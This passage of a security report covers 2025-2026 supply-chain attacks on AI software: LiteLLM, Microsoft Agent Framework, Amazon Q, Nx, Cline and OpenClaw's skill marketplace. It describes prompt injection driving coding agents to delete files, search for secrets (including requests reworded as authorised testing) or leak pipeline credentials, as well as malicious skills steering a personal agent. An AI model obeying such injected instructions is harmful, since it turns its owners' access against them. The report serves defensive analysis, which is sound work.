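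The relaxed rule probably mattered less than it appears to. Wang points out that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to weaken or remove the device requirement. If so, relaxing the rule made the attack quieter but wasn't necessary for it. This is a company's judgement about its own mistake, but it fits the rest of the evidence, since the attacker had used the token an hour earlier to remove the repository's restrictions.

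The same point undermines LiteLLM's statement on the day of the attack that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". LiteLLM had several controls, but they were not independent, because one token could turn them off. The device in the office could stop someone with the owner's token only if the owner's account couldn't change the rule requiring the device.

LiteLLM's signature did not protect users either. A signed record of origin could have exposed the March uploads, but version 1.107.0 came from LiteLLM's own pipeline with a valid signature, so checking it would only have confirmed the release's origin.

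### The morning of October 21

The company's account and The Hacker News together give a close record of the attack. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the release repository's protections and redirects the pipeline to the malicious copy |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | The pipeline publishes 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images follow |
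| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release jobs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious releases |
| 13:23 | PyPI freezes 1.107.0 |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed the Docker images or replaced them with clean ones |

Machluf found the release in less than half an hour, but LiteLLM did not learn of it for most of another hour. The company then had the package frozen within about 30 minutes. The Docker images took longer because staff had to wake the people who had access to the image registry. The exposure lasted about an hour and three quarters on PyPI and just over two and a half hours for the images.

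Customers who ran the official Docker image were safe in March, but this time the attacker's images carried the labels that many servers use to fetch the current version, including one that contains the word "stable". A company that had switched to the official image because it was safe in March would have been exposed if it fetched the image by one of these labels during the window. Customers who used the private enterprise release were unaffected.

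Martin reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, well below the 119,000 in March. The shorter window explains only part of the difference. At the normal rate in March, users would have made roughly 177,000 installations in the October window, and about 28 per cent of them would have fetched the malicious version, against 40 to 50 per cent in March. More users may have pinned their versions after the first attack, but this comparison assumes that the normal rate stayed the same, and it could easily have changed in seven months.

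### LLMjacking

The release contained a credential stealer and a backdoor, a hidden way to run more code on the machine later. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that both ran whenever Python started. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the stealer took the keys used to log in to servers, credentials for the three largest cloud services, passwords saved in browsers and tokens for AI coding tools. It also copied the model providers' keys from the gateway's database.

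The attacker was using some of the stolen credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. Wiz saw credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, being tested to find which of Amazon's AI models each account could run. Wiz said this matched a known pattern called LLMjacking, in which criminals use stolen accounts to run AI models at the victims' expense.

Models are expensive to run at scale and providers charge by use, so access to someone else's account is immediately valuable. A thief with a working provider key can start running models at once, while someone who steals a customer database has to find a buyer or extort the owner. The victim of a stolen key may not notice until the charges mount up.

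The attacker also looked for model access inside LiteLLM. Wang reports that the search through the company's internal systems had "a primary focus on upstream inference API tokens", which are the keys for calling model providers. The attacker also wrote or used malware that collected model access from gateways, and then checked the stolen cloud accounts for it.

Wiz's findings don't establish that LLMjacking was the attackers' only purpose. Wiz described activity that resembled LLMjacking but did not describe a completed theft. Checking which models an account can use is a step before running up charges on it. A thief who wanted only provider keys would also have had little need for a backdoor. The same cloud credentials can give a thief access to storage and databases as well as models.

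An intruder with access to a gateway can also do more than use its models for free. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes LLMjacking as the usual concern about poorly protected LiteLLM gateways and reports how Wiz tried to find out whether an intruder could do worse. One flaw, CVE-2026-59821, let a logged-in user run code with full control of the underlying machine, and an attacker could then steal its cloud credentials. The researchers used Anthropic's coding agent to search LiteLLM's code for such flaws.

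Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified. The malware in both attacks ran every time Python started, but that is weak evidence for blaming TeamPCP, because the group had published its code in May for others to use.

### Known harm and what LiteLLM changed

The best-documented losses are LiteLLM's own. The attacker took GitHub tokens belonging to three people and tokens for several internal systems, and controlled the company's repositories for eleven days. Wiz's observation shows that some users lost working cloud credentials, or at least credentials worth testing. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26, but that is little reassurance so soon after an attack. The list of organisations exposed in the March campaign appeared only in August, and companies that find an unexplained AI bill may never trace it to a package they installed weeks before.

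LiteLLM told anyone who had installed 1.107.0 on a computer connected to the internet to assume that their credentials had been stolen, and to change every password and key the computer could reach. The Korean summary advises users to delete the malicious files before installing a clean version, since the stealer or the backdoor could otherwise survive the update.

The company locked its public registries against new releases and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker had not touched. It then worked on the assumption that the attacker had copied every token, key and login device it owned, and began revoking the tokens for all its internal systems and suppliers, although revoking a single token in May would have been enough.

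On October 23, LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its Docker images, and in November it moved to keyless signing. Under this system, the pipeline receives a short-lived certificate for each release, so there is no permanent signing key that a thief could copy during a break-in and later use to forge a release. Keyless signing would not have exposed 1.107.0 as malicious, because LiteLLM's real pipeline produced that version and would have signed it under either system.

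LiteLLM also decided to make private distribution of urgent fixes permanent. It did so because of how quickly attackers can now use AI models to compare a fixed version with the old one and find the flaw, not because of the October attack. The company says it now assumes that "attack traffic, that previously followed advisories, now follows releases". Private distribution gives enterprise customers a head start, while users of the free version wait longer for the most serious fixes. LiteLLM says it is considering how to include free users.

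During the trial, telling customers about the fix and getting them to install it was harder than building the registry, and the embargo ran a week longer than planned. LiteLLM concluded that it could publish everything twice in an emergency but not for long, and it is replacing the trial registry with one designed for permanent use.

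## Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026: two malicious releases in 33 minutes

On November 17, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft Agent Framework to PyPI, 33 minutes apart. Both stole credentials, mainly for Microsoft's cloud service Azure and for build pipelines. The attack was far smaller than either of the LiteLLM attacks, with probably a few hundred downloads at most. Microsoft issued a public statement eight days later but did not explain how the attacker had published under its name.

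### What the framework is for

Developers use Microsoft Agent Framework to build agents in Python or on Microsoft's .NET platform. *Introducing Microsoft Agent Framework* (Maguire, 2025) describes it as a combination of three earlier Microsoft tools. Semantic Kernel connects language models to a program's functions, AutoGen lets several agents work together, and Process Framework runs workflows with set steps. The framework can also use GitHub's Copilot as an agent's engine. Microsoft says these agents can run shell commands, work with files, fetch web pages and connect to MCP servers.

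The attacker targeted agent-framework, a meta-package whose main job is to install the framework's separate parts. According to PyPI, it contains "all the core and optional packages". Developers who had installed only the parts they needed were safe. In Microsoft's statement on the attack, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) says that the other Python packages and the .NET version were unaffected.

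Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* puts the package's downloads at about 190,000 a month. LiteLLM has roughly 500 times as many.

### The two releases

The last legitimate version, 1.26.0, dates from November 12. The first malicious version, 1.26.1, appeared at 20:35 UTC on November 17, and 1.26.2 followed at about 21:08. Both were gone by about 21:30, according to the timeline Wiz published the same day (Read, 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*).

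Endor Labs detected each release within three minutes. Tadros (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Was Taken Offline* that programs such as Renovate, which watch for new versions of a project's dependencies, were proposing the malicious releases as updates within six minutes. A project that accepted these updates without review could have installed the malware almost immediately.

The second upload suggests that the first response was incomplete. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) cites the security company OX Security as saying that 1.26.1 had already disappeared when the attacker uploaded 1.26.2. If so, whoever removed the first release had left the attacker's publishing access in place. The timings from Endor Labs are consistent with this account but do not prove it, since they show only that 1.26.1 was gone by 21:13, five minutes after the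 second upload. In either case, the attacker could still publish half an hour after a security company had detected the first release.

Version 1.26.2 contained much the same malware under different names, so a company that searched only for traces of 1.26.1 would have missed it.

### The credentials it sought

As in both LiteLLM attacks, the malware ran whenever Python started. Applications kept working normally because the malicious releases still installed the genuine core of the framework. The attacker also gave the malware's parts names that suggested telemetry, the routine usage reporting built into many programs.

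The malware collected passwords and keys from the settings of running programs and from saved login files. These included credentials for Azure, package registries, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The malware also tried to obtain new credentials. Azure can give a program its own identity, so developers don't have to store a password with it. The program requests a temporary token from Azure, but other code running in the same environment can request one too. The malware requested tokens for 12 Azure services, including storage and the vault where companies keep other secrets. The second release also requested the identity tokens that GitHub issues to pipelines. Some companies' Azure accounts accept these tokens instead of a password.

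This complicates the usual advice to replace every stolen credential. The security company SafeDep, quoted in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026), warned that "rotating stored secrets does not cover those" newly issued tokens. The tokens expire on their own, but a thief may first use one to set up more lasting access. Taylor therefore advises affected users to replace their credentials and also check their cloud and pipeline logs from November 17 onward.

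The attempt to obtain new tokens may have failed. According to KBY Technologies, the security company JFrog found that the malware's request to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build pipeline service, contained an error that would have made it fail. StepSecurity, a pipeline security company, had not confirmed that the malware obtained any new token. But JFrog noted that the malware could still steal a pipeline's existing access token if a build step's settings contained it.

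PyPI can stop further downloads of the malware but can't delete copies that companies have already saved in caches, container images and internal mirrors (private copies of a registry). Microsoft tells users to delete these copies and rebuild from a clean image. JFrog warned that the normal uninstall command starts Python, which runs the malware again.

### How the releases reached PyPI

The attacker probably uploaded the releases directly, as in the March attack on LiteLLM. According to Read, Microsoft's GitHub repository had no release labelled 1.26.1, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes the package in two formats, along with a core package of the same version. The attacker published 1.26.1 in only one format, and it still depended on the previous version of the core package.

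Microsoft's normal release process would have produced the second format and the matching core package, so their absence suggests a direct upload. The clean repository alone would be weaker evidence, since the malicious code in LiteLLM's October release came from a copy of the project elsewhere. Taylor also says the malicious code was in the published packages and not in the repository.

It is still unclear how the attacker got permission to publish. A direct upload requires a publishing token or access to an account with publishing rights. The attacker could have stolen either from a laptop or a pipeline, or obtained it through an earlier breach. The Register, a technology news site, suggested that the attacker had gained access to an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation, but KBY Technologies found no confirmation of this. Microsoft's statement of November 25 gives no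 cause and refers readers to the official Python advisory for technical details.

Microsoft took the framework's GitHub repository offline within hours of the attack. It was still offline on November 25, and Taylor said it would stay offline "until we can confidently determine it is safe to re-enable". Microsoft may not yet have been able to rule out a break-in beyond PyPI. The shutdown may also have been a precaution, since a company that doesn't know how an attacker got in has good reason to close whatever it can.

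At least eight repositories for ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running AI models, vanished from GitHub the same evening. Cornelißen (2026) found in *ONNX Runtime ist von GitHub verschwunden* that people could still install the finished packages from registries, but builds that downloaded files directly from GitHub failed. One installer skipped a component it could no longer fetch and still reported success, so the developers noticed it was missing only when their program needed it. Many projects depend on ONNX Runtime through other packages without their developers knowing. Neither Microsoft nor the security companies have linked the repositories' disappearance to the malware.

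### From downloads to victims

Wiz reports that the package normally gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or about 4 a minute. At that rate, the malicious releases would have received roughly 220 downloads in the 55 minutes from 20:35 to 21:30.

The exposure window may have been shorter. Wiz says only that the releases were no longer available by 21:30, so they could have disappeared somewhat earlier. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end of the window at about 21:20, which would give about 180 downloads. Tadros says that both releases were gone within 41 minutes of the first upload, which would give about 170.

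The average rate gives only a rough estimate for any particular hour. It includes nights and weekends, but the attack happened on a Tuesday afternoon in the United States, when developers and their pipelines were probably busier than average. It also includes downloads of older, safe versions that users had pinned. In the two LiteLLM attacks, about 28 to 50 per cent of installations appear to have fetched the malicious release. At the same rates, about 60 to 110 of 220 downloads would have been malicious, though Agent Framework's users may have different habits.

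A count of actual downloads is better than an estimate from average traffic, but even a count, such as the 49,000 downloads of LiteLLM's October release, doesn't give the number of victims. It can be too high, because security companies download new packages to scan them and one pipeline may download the same release several times. It can also be too low, because a company's internal mirror may download a release once and pass it on to hundreds of machines.

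The malware sent its data to a free public service that records incoming web requests, which developers normally use for testing. Read confirmed that the service captured at most 50 requests from the malware. One machine could have sent several of these, because the malware ran each time Python started, and researchers studying the malware could have sent others. Data from some infected machines may never have arrived, because the malware did not retry failed transfers and the service was refusing requests when JFrog checked it. The attacker therefore received at most 50 sets of data through this service, but more than 50 machines may have run the malware.

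Even 50 sets could do considerable damage, because each could contain several working credentials. Aikido says the attack "hurts most" in build pipelines, because the malware had access to everything the running job could use. If that included permission to publish software, one stolen set could start another supply-chain attack, as a single stolen token did at LiteLLM in March.

Attackers have automated parts of this work. Microsoft (2026) found that malware from the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign checked whether stolen npm tokens worked, obtained publishing rights and listed packages. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using an agentic tool called ARTEX to search GitHub for exposed application credentials. The attackers' agents then used those credentials to act inside the victims' organisations. One person could also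 check fifty sets by hand.

### Mistral and durabletask

Attackers had poisoned two other Python packages from AI suppliers in May 2026, one from the French company Mistral and one from Microsoft.

On May 11, as part of Mini Shai-Hulud, attackers published a version of Mistral's Python library, mistralai, that the company had never released. According to LiteLLM, the campaign included malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. When a program on a Linux machine loaded the Mistral library, the added code downloaded a credential stealer disguised as a popular Hugging Face library. On machines that appeared to be in certain regions, the malware also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file.

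PyPI quarantined the whole Mistral project, which made the legitimate versions unavailable along with the malicious one. LiteLLM was unaffected because its gateway calls Mistral's service directly rather than through the company's library. This avoids one dependency, but LiteLLM's developers have to write and maintain the connection themselves.

Eight days later, attackers published three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask within 35 minutes. Developers use the package to build long-running workflows that can resume after an interruption. It isn't specifically an AI product, but people download it more than 400,000 times a month, about twice as often as agent-framework. StepSecurity found that the attackers had used genuine publishing credentials to upload the versions directly to PyPI, bypassing Microsoft's pipeline. Microsoft confirmed the compromise and withdrew the malicious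 versions. The 14 lines of added code fetched a much larger program that could steal secrets from every major cloud provider.

The breach led to another in June. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after attackers planted credential-stealing malware aimed at users of AI coding tools. StepSecurity traced the attack to the contributor whose credentials the attacker had used against durabletask on May 19. Microsoft shut down the repositories 17 days later, on June 5, so either the first clean-up left the attacker with some access or the attacker stole the contributor's credentials again.

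The evidence for links between the incidents varies:

| Incidents | Evidence for a link | Status |
|---|---|---|
| durabletask and the June attack on Microsoft's repositories | Both involved the same contributor's account | Established |
| Mistral and durabletask | Published reports attribute both to TeamPCP | Likely |
| durabletask and Agent Framework | Both are Microsoft packages, and the uploads followed a similar pattern | Not established |

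The Mistral and durabletask attacks are likely linked. LiteLLM names TeamPCP as the publisher of the malicious Mistral package, and *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) attributes the compromise of an official Microsoft Python package to the same group. The official durabletask advisory in OSV, a public vulnerability database, also cites reports that connect the attack to TeamPCP and Mini Shai-Hulud. Similar code would be weaker evidence because TeamPCP had published its own code, which others could reuse. The Mistral malware also avoided computers set to Russian, but Tom's Hardware cautions that such checks don't reliably identify an attacker.

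Read mentions the durabletask attack but says that Wiz has not linked it to Agent Framework. The two products are related. *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production* (Dresher, 2026) presents an extension to Agent Framework that Microsoft also lists under Durable Task. Some of the same people or systems may therefore have had access to both packages, but no public evidence shows that they did. The durabletask malware fetched a large program with tools for many clouds, while the Agent Framework releases contained a simpler stealer that focused on Azure and sent everything it stole to a free testing service.

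The August arrests of two alleged TeamPCP members don't settle whether the group was involved in the November attack. It would be more useful to know which token or account the attacker used for the November uploads, and whether the earlier breaches had exposed it.

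## Amazon Q, Nx and Cline: coding assistants used against their own users

In three incidents between July 2025 and February 2026, a coding assistant was part of the attack. The malware in the LiteLLM and Microsoft attacks, by contrast, would have worked just as well inside a popular package unrelated to AI.

| Incident | Role of the assistant | How the attacker got in | What reached users |
|---|---|---|---|
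| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Delivery route for a destructive instruction | An automatic build exposed a token to a stranger's code | An instruction that failed to run |
| Nx, August 2025 | Instrument for finding secrets | A pipeline job ran a stranger's text as a command | Malware that published their secrets |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probable entry point | An AI helper could follow instructions in bug reports | An agent they had not asked for |

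### Amazon Q: a destructive instruction in an official release

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code had been installed more than 964,000 times by July 2025, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). That figure covers every version of the extension, so it doesn't measure how many people received the malicious version.

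Amazon Q version 1.84.0, released on July 17, contained code from an outsider, who wrote it to start the assistant with its permission prompts off and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The assistant could have used any cloud login saved on the machine.

In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the intruder says they simply submitted a pull request. The Stack quotes Corey Quinn, an AWS commentator, as saying that it "got merged", which would mean Amazon had accepted a stranger's change.

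AWS gives a different account, in which nobody at Amazon needed to approve the pull request. Its build service, CodeBuild, automatically built pull requests from strangers. According to AWS (2025), the code in one of them ran in an environment that held a GitHub token, and the intruder extracted the token. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) adds that the token had wider permissions than it should have had. The intruder could therefore commit code directly to the extension's repository, and the release process included it automatically.

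LiteLLM's scanner had the same kind of unnecessary access in March 2026. AWS now strongly advises customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically, because that code can access anything the build environment can.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* reconstructs the dates from public GitHub records. The intruder added the code on July 13 and disguised one commit with the description of another contributor's change. Amazon removed the code late on July 18 and released a clean version, 1.85.0, about four and a half hours later. The malicious version had been current for about 31 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that AWS also changed its rules for outside contributions on July 18, but AWS did not publish a security bulletin until July 23, hours after 404 Media's story.

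AWS said it had inspected the code and found a syntax error that stopped the instruction from taking effect, and that the incident had not affected any customer resources. Red Canary's *Threats to AI infrastructure* likewise attributes the failure to an incomplete command. The intruder claimed to have broken the code deliberately, as a warning about Amazon's security. Wiz's *CodeBreach* points out that the code still ran on users' machines, although it failed.

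Quinn objected that Amazon couldn't know whether anyone had been harmed, because the assistant would have recorded its deletions in a file on the user's machine, where Amazon couldn't see it. This objection would be serious if the code had worked on some machines and failed on others. But AWS is probably right about the instruction, because it based its claim on the code, and an incomplete command should fail in the same way everywhere.

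It is less certain that the intruder did nothing else with the access. AWS found that the intruder had also obtained the token for a second repository, which holds the AWS software development kit for .NET. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, asked AWS to disclose the stolen token's permissions and how long AWS's repositories had been vulnerable. Wiz later found the same kind of weakness in the builds of other AWS repositories. AWS (2026) responded by auditing all of its open-source projects and says, based on the logs, that nobody else had exploited the weakness.

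Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the security company Chainguard, told The Stack that "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." That fairly describes the break-in, which an attacker could have used to ship ordinary malware. The assistant affected only the last step, where the intruder could write the destructive part as English instructions for it to carry out.

An attacker can also do this without a poisoned release. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that text in a malicious file could make the assistant run commands without the user's confirmation, if the user had a chat open and deliberately accessed the file.

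### Nx: malware that asked the victims' assistants for help

Developers use Nx to build and test JavaScript projects. It is installed about 6 million times a week, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx company's post-mortem. On August 26, 2025, attackers used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of Nx and several related packages. Most were available for up to about four hours. Two smaller packages stayed on npm for almost 12 hours, according to the company's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *mal-2025-41439* (2025).

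The break-in did not involve AI. On August 21, Nx had added a pipeline job to check pull request titles, but a flaw in the job let outsiders run commands by putting them in a title. The job had enough access to start the publishing pipeline, which held the npm token. Someone posted about the flaw on X about six hours after Nx introduced it. The team removed the job from the main branch the next afternoon, but copies remained on older branches. The attacker apparently used one of those copies to steal the token on August 24.

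When someone installed a malicious version, it collected their passwords and keys and posted them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that the data stayed public for around eight hours before GitHub disabled the repositories, long enough for other criminals to copy it.

Some victims didn't use Nx in any of their projects. Nx's extension for Visual Studio Code installed the newest version of Nx just to check its version number, so opening the editor could run the malware.

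Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the malware exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 different secrets that researchers verified. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to publish more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. One organisation had over 700 repositories exposed. In a later wave, which began on August 31, the attackers used two accounts to publish more than 500 of another victim's repositories.

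Slow revocation made the later waves possible. Almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the leaked data. The share fell to about 5 per cent only after GitHub revoked tokens itself. Many companies did not know they needed to act, because the stolen data appeared in their employees' personal accounts. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most said they had not known about the leak until then.

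The malware also searched for command-line assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. It ran any it found with permission prompts turned off and instructed them to list files that might contain secrets. About half of the victims had at least one of these assistants installed.

Wiz measured how the assistants responded and found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, while Gemini refused less often. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the program could, by default, search only the folder it was working in. Other attempts failed because an account had no credit or the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and listed harmless files. The attackers obtained data through the assistants in under a quarter of cases.

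Even then, Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files that the assistants had helped to select. That is at most about 5 per cent of the 2,000 verified secrets in the whole attack. The malware collected tokens and keys with ordinary code, so victims could lose those even if the assistant refused.

The refusal rate also depended on how the attackers worded their request, which they changed several times during the attack. Wiz links some of the refusals to a version that presented the search as authorised security testing. A limit on which folders an assistant can read applies however the request is worded, if the software enforces it for every tool.

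The attackers may have used coding assistants because a request in plain language is flexible and security software may not recognise it as malicious. But this also made the attacks less reliable, because they depended on each victim having a working assistant that would accept the request and search in the right place.

Users reported the malware on GitHub at 8:30 p.m. Eastern time, but the Nx team didn't notice for almost an hour and a half, during which the attackers published more malicious versions. The malicious packages lacked the signed record of origin that recent Nx releases carried, which helped the team work out that they had not come from its pipeline. However, npm does not block packages without such a record. Nx has since stopped using long-lived publishing tokens, and a person must now approve each release with a second login factor.

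### Cline: from a bug report to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in an editor or from the command line. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added an AI helper to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Each new report started a pipeline job in which Anthropic's coding agent read the report and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Cline's *Post-mortem* calls this setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

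The maintainers had restricted the job in other ways. It could read the project's code but not change it, and it had no direct access to the publishing credentials, so it looked much like the many agent workflows that can only label or comment on reports.

The restrictions failed because the job was not isolated from the rest of the pipeline. GitHub lets a repository's jobs reuse saved files so that they run faster, and the job that published Cline's nightly test versions relied on files that the sorting job could tamper with. An attacker who controlled the AI helper could therefore reach the nightly job and its credentials. The full route to users crossed five trust boundaries:

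| From | To | Why an attacker could cross |
|---|---|---|
| A public bug report | The agent's instructions | The report's title became part of the text that the agent worked from |
| The agent | The machine running the job | Cline allowed the agent to run shell commands |
| The sorting job | The nightly release job | The two jobs shared saved files |
| Test releases | Official releases | The same credentials could publish both |
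| The npm registry | Users' machines | npm accepted the stolen token, and installing the package ran a script inside it |

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness in late December and described it in *Clinejection*. He tested the first steps on a copy of the repository, where Claude followed the planted instruction every time. He reported the problem privately on January 1, 2026, through GitHub and by email. Over the next five weeks he sent two more emails and a message to Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the helper within 30 minutes.

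By then, someone may already have stolen the credentials. Khan had seen unexplained failures in the nightly release job between January 31 and February 3, which suggested that an intruder had tampered with its saved files. On February 10 someone emailed him anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials for Cline's packages on npm and OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones no longer worked.

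But Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. Staff had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. This was arguably an easier mistake to make than LiteLLM's failure to revoke its master key, since Cline's staff had tried to revoke the token and seen apparent confirmation. Still, the anonymous email gave them a specific reason to check again and a week to do it.

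At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only addition was a script that installed the personal agent OpenClaw on the user's machine. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity flagged the release within 14 minutes, partly because it lacked a signed record of origin. Cline published a clean version almost eight hours after the malicious one, which people and pipelines downloaded about 4,000 times.

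Cline had already set up publishing with short-lived credentials. But *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) found from the package's public records that Cline had apparently not told npm to stop accepting older tokens. If it had, the stolen token could not have been used to publish this release, even though nobody had revoked it.

Security companies disagreed about how dangerous the result was. Likhith considers OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install without consent because it can run permanently in the background with access to files and the command line. Plate found that the release did not start OpenClaw's background service, and thought the attack was more like a prank. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw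 installations that day.

A low rating is reasonable only because of the program the attacker chose to install. The same script could have installed a credential stealer on every machine that fetched the release. Cline had successfully replaced the credentials for its editor extension on February 9, which mattered because the extension had far more users. Cline had announced 5 million installs of the extension, while the command-line program had about 419,000 downloads in the month before the attack.

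The attacker probably got the token through the AI helper, but this is not proven. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats the connection as a fact, while SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. Khan calls the helper the most obvious way in but not a certain one. The circumstantial evidence is strong. The nightly job held the stolen token and showed signs of tampering while the helper was active, and Cline's post-mortem gives no other explanation for the leak.

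Cline admitted that its response to Khan's report had been unacceptably slow and said it was setting up a formal process with deadlines. It removed the AI helper, and any replacement will have read access but will not be able to run shell commands. Release jobs no longer use shared saved files, and Cline now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials. Staff must also test that a revoked credential has stopped working, a check that would by itself have prevented the February 17 release.

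At both Nx and Cline, a stranger could use a title submitted on GitHub to take over a minor pipeline job and from there reach a publishing token. At Nx, the title ran as a command because of a mistake in an ordinary script, which developers can fix completely by making the script treat titles as plain text. Cline's AI helper had to interpret bug reports to sort them, and prompt injection has no comparable fix. Cline could still have made the helper much safer by separating the untrusted text from privileged actions. If the helper had only been able to suggest labels, in a job that shared nothing with the release process, an attacker who fooled it could have done little more than mislabel bug reports.

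## OpenClaw: a popular personal agent and its marketplace of add-ons

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as Signal and Telegram. It is the program that Cline's attacker installed on users' machines without their consent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 and renamed it several times, so it also appears in reports from early 2026 as Clawdbot or Moltbot. By March 2, 2026, it had 247,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and announced a non-profit foundation to look after the project. According to OpenClaw's blog, Microsoft has built its Autopilot on it.

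The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework first needed a way to publish under a trusted name. Reaching OpenClaw's users was easier, because almost anyone could publish skills on its marketplace, ClawHub.

### What the agent can reach

A personal agent such as OpenClaw needs a login for each email and messaging service it handles. OpenClaw can also use the files and command line of the computer it runs on. Like LiteLLM's agent platform, it works unattended, so it has to store those logins. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that OpenClaw stored access tokens and keys in unencrypted files. Anyone who could read those files could take over the connected accounts and send messages as the owner.

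Strangers can also reach the agent by writing to its owner. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* considers an owner who asks for a list of tasks from their Telegram messages. The agent has to read every message to make the list, and it treats a link from an unknown sender as being as trustworthy as one from family. An encrypted chat app doesn't help, since the agent reads the messages after decryption. OpenClaw also has a lasting memory, so an instruction hidden in a forwarded greeting may still influence it a week later, when the owner is unlikely to connect its behavior to the message.

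### Exposed installations and early flaws

Some owners made their agents reachable from the public internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices and services, had identified 21,639 exposed instances by January 31, 2026 (SecurityWeek, 2026).

An internet scan counts the programs that respond at public addresses, but it doesn't show how many people own them or how many an intruder could break into.

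The main flaw of those months, CVE-2026-25253, also affected agents that were kept off the public internet. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) explains that OpenClaw's control page trusted a server address in a link and sent its saved login token there without asking. If the owner clicked a malicious link, the attacker could use the token to run commands through the owner's agent. The connection came from the owner's browser, so even an agent that accepted connections only from its own computer was vulnerable. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8, and the project fixed it on January 30.

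According to BeyondMachines' *OpenClaw Patches High-Severity Website-to-Local Hijacking Vulnerability*, a second flaw let a malicious website silently take over an agent on a visitor's computer, without a click, until version 2026.2.25 fixed the problem. Together, the two flaws put far more agents at risk than a scan could find.

In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger counts 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30. The project closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that their senders had marked critical. Steinberger says researchers treat every CVE against such a well-known project as "a career trophy". The project still published 535 reports, a large number for under four months, and 14 of them were critical.

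### How a text file can do a program's work

An OpenClaw skill usually consists of a script and a text file with instructions for the agent on how to use it. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of ways to test agents, OpenClaw looks through the descriptions of its installed skills and picks one that suits the request. Bhardwaj says an owner could install a skill from ClawHub with one command, after which it ran with all the agent's privileges. In early 2026 ClawHub did not require a review, a signature or a statement of what the skill needed to access.

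An agent may add a skill that its owner didn't choose. *VeriGrey* reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub was one that lets an agent find and add other skills as needed.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) explains that when OpenClaw loads a skill, it adds the skill's text to the model's input, where it influences the model's reasoning. A malicious skill doesn't have to contain code for whatever it does, as ordinary malware does, because the agent already has a command line, a network connection and the owner's logins. If the model follows the skill's instructions, the agent uses these to carry them out. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill from the agent's authority, so the skill's author can act through accounts the owner has already logged in to.

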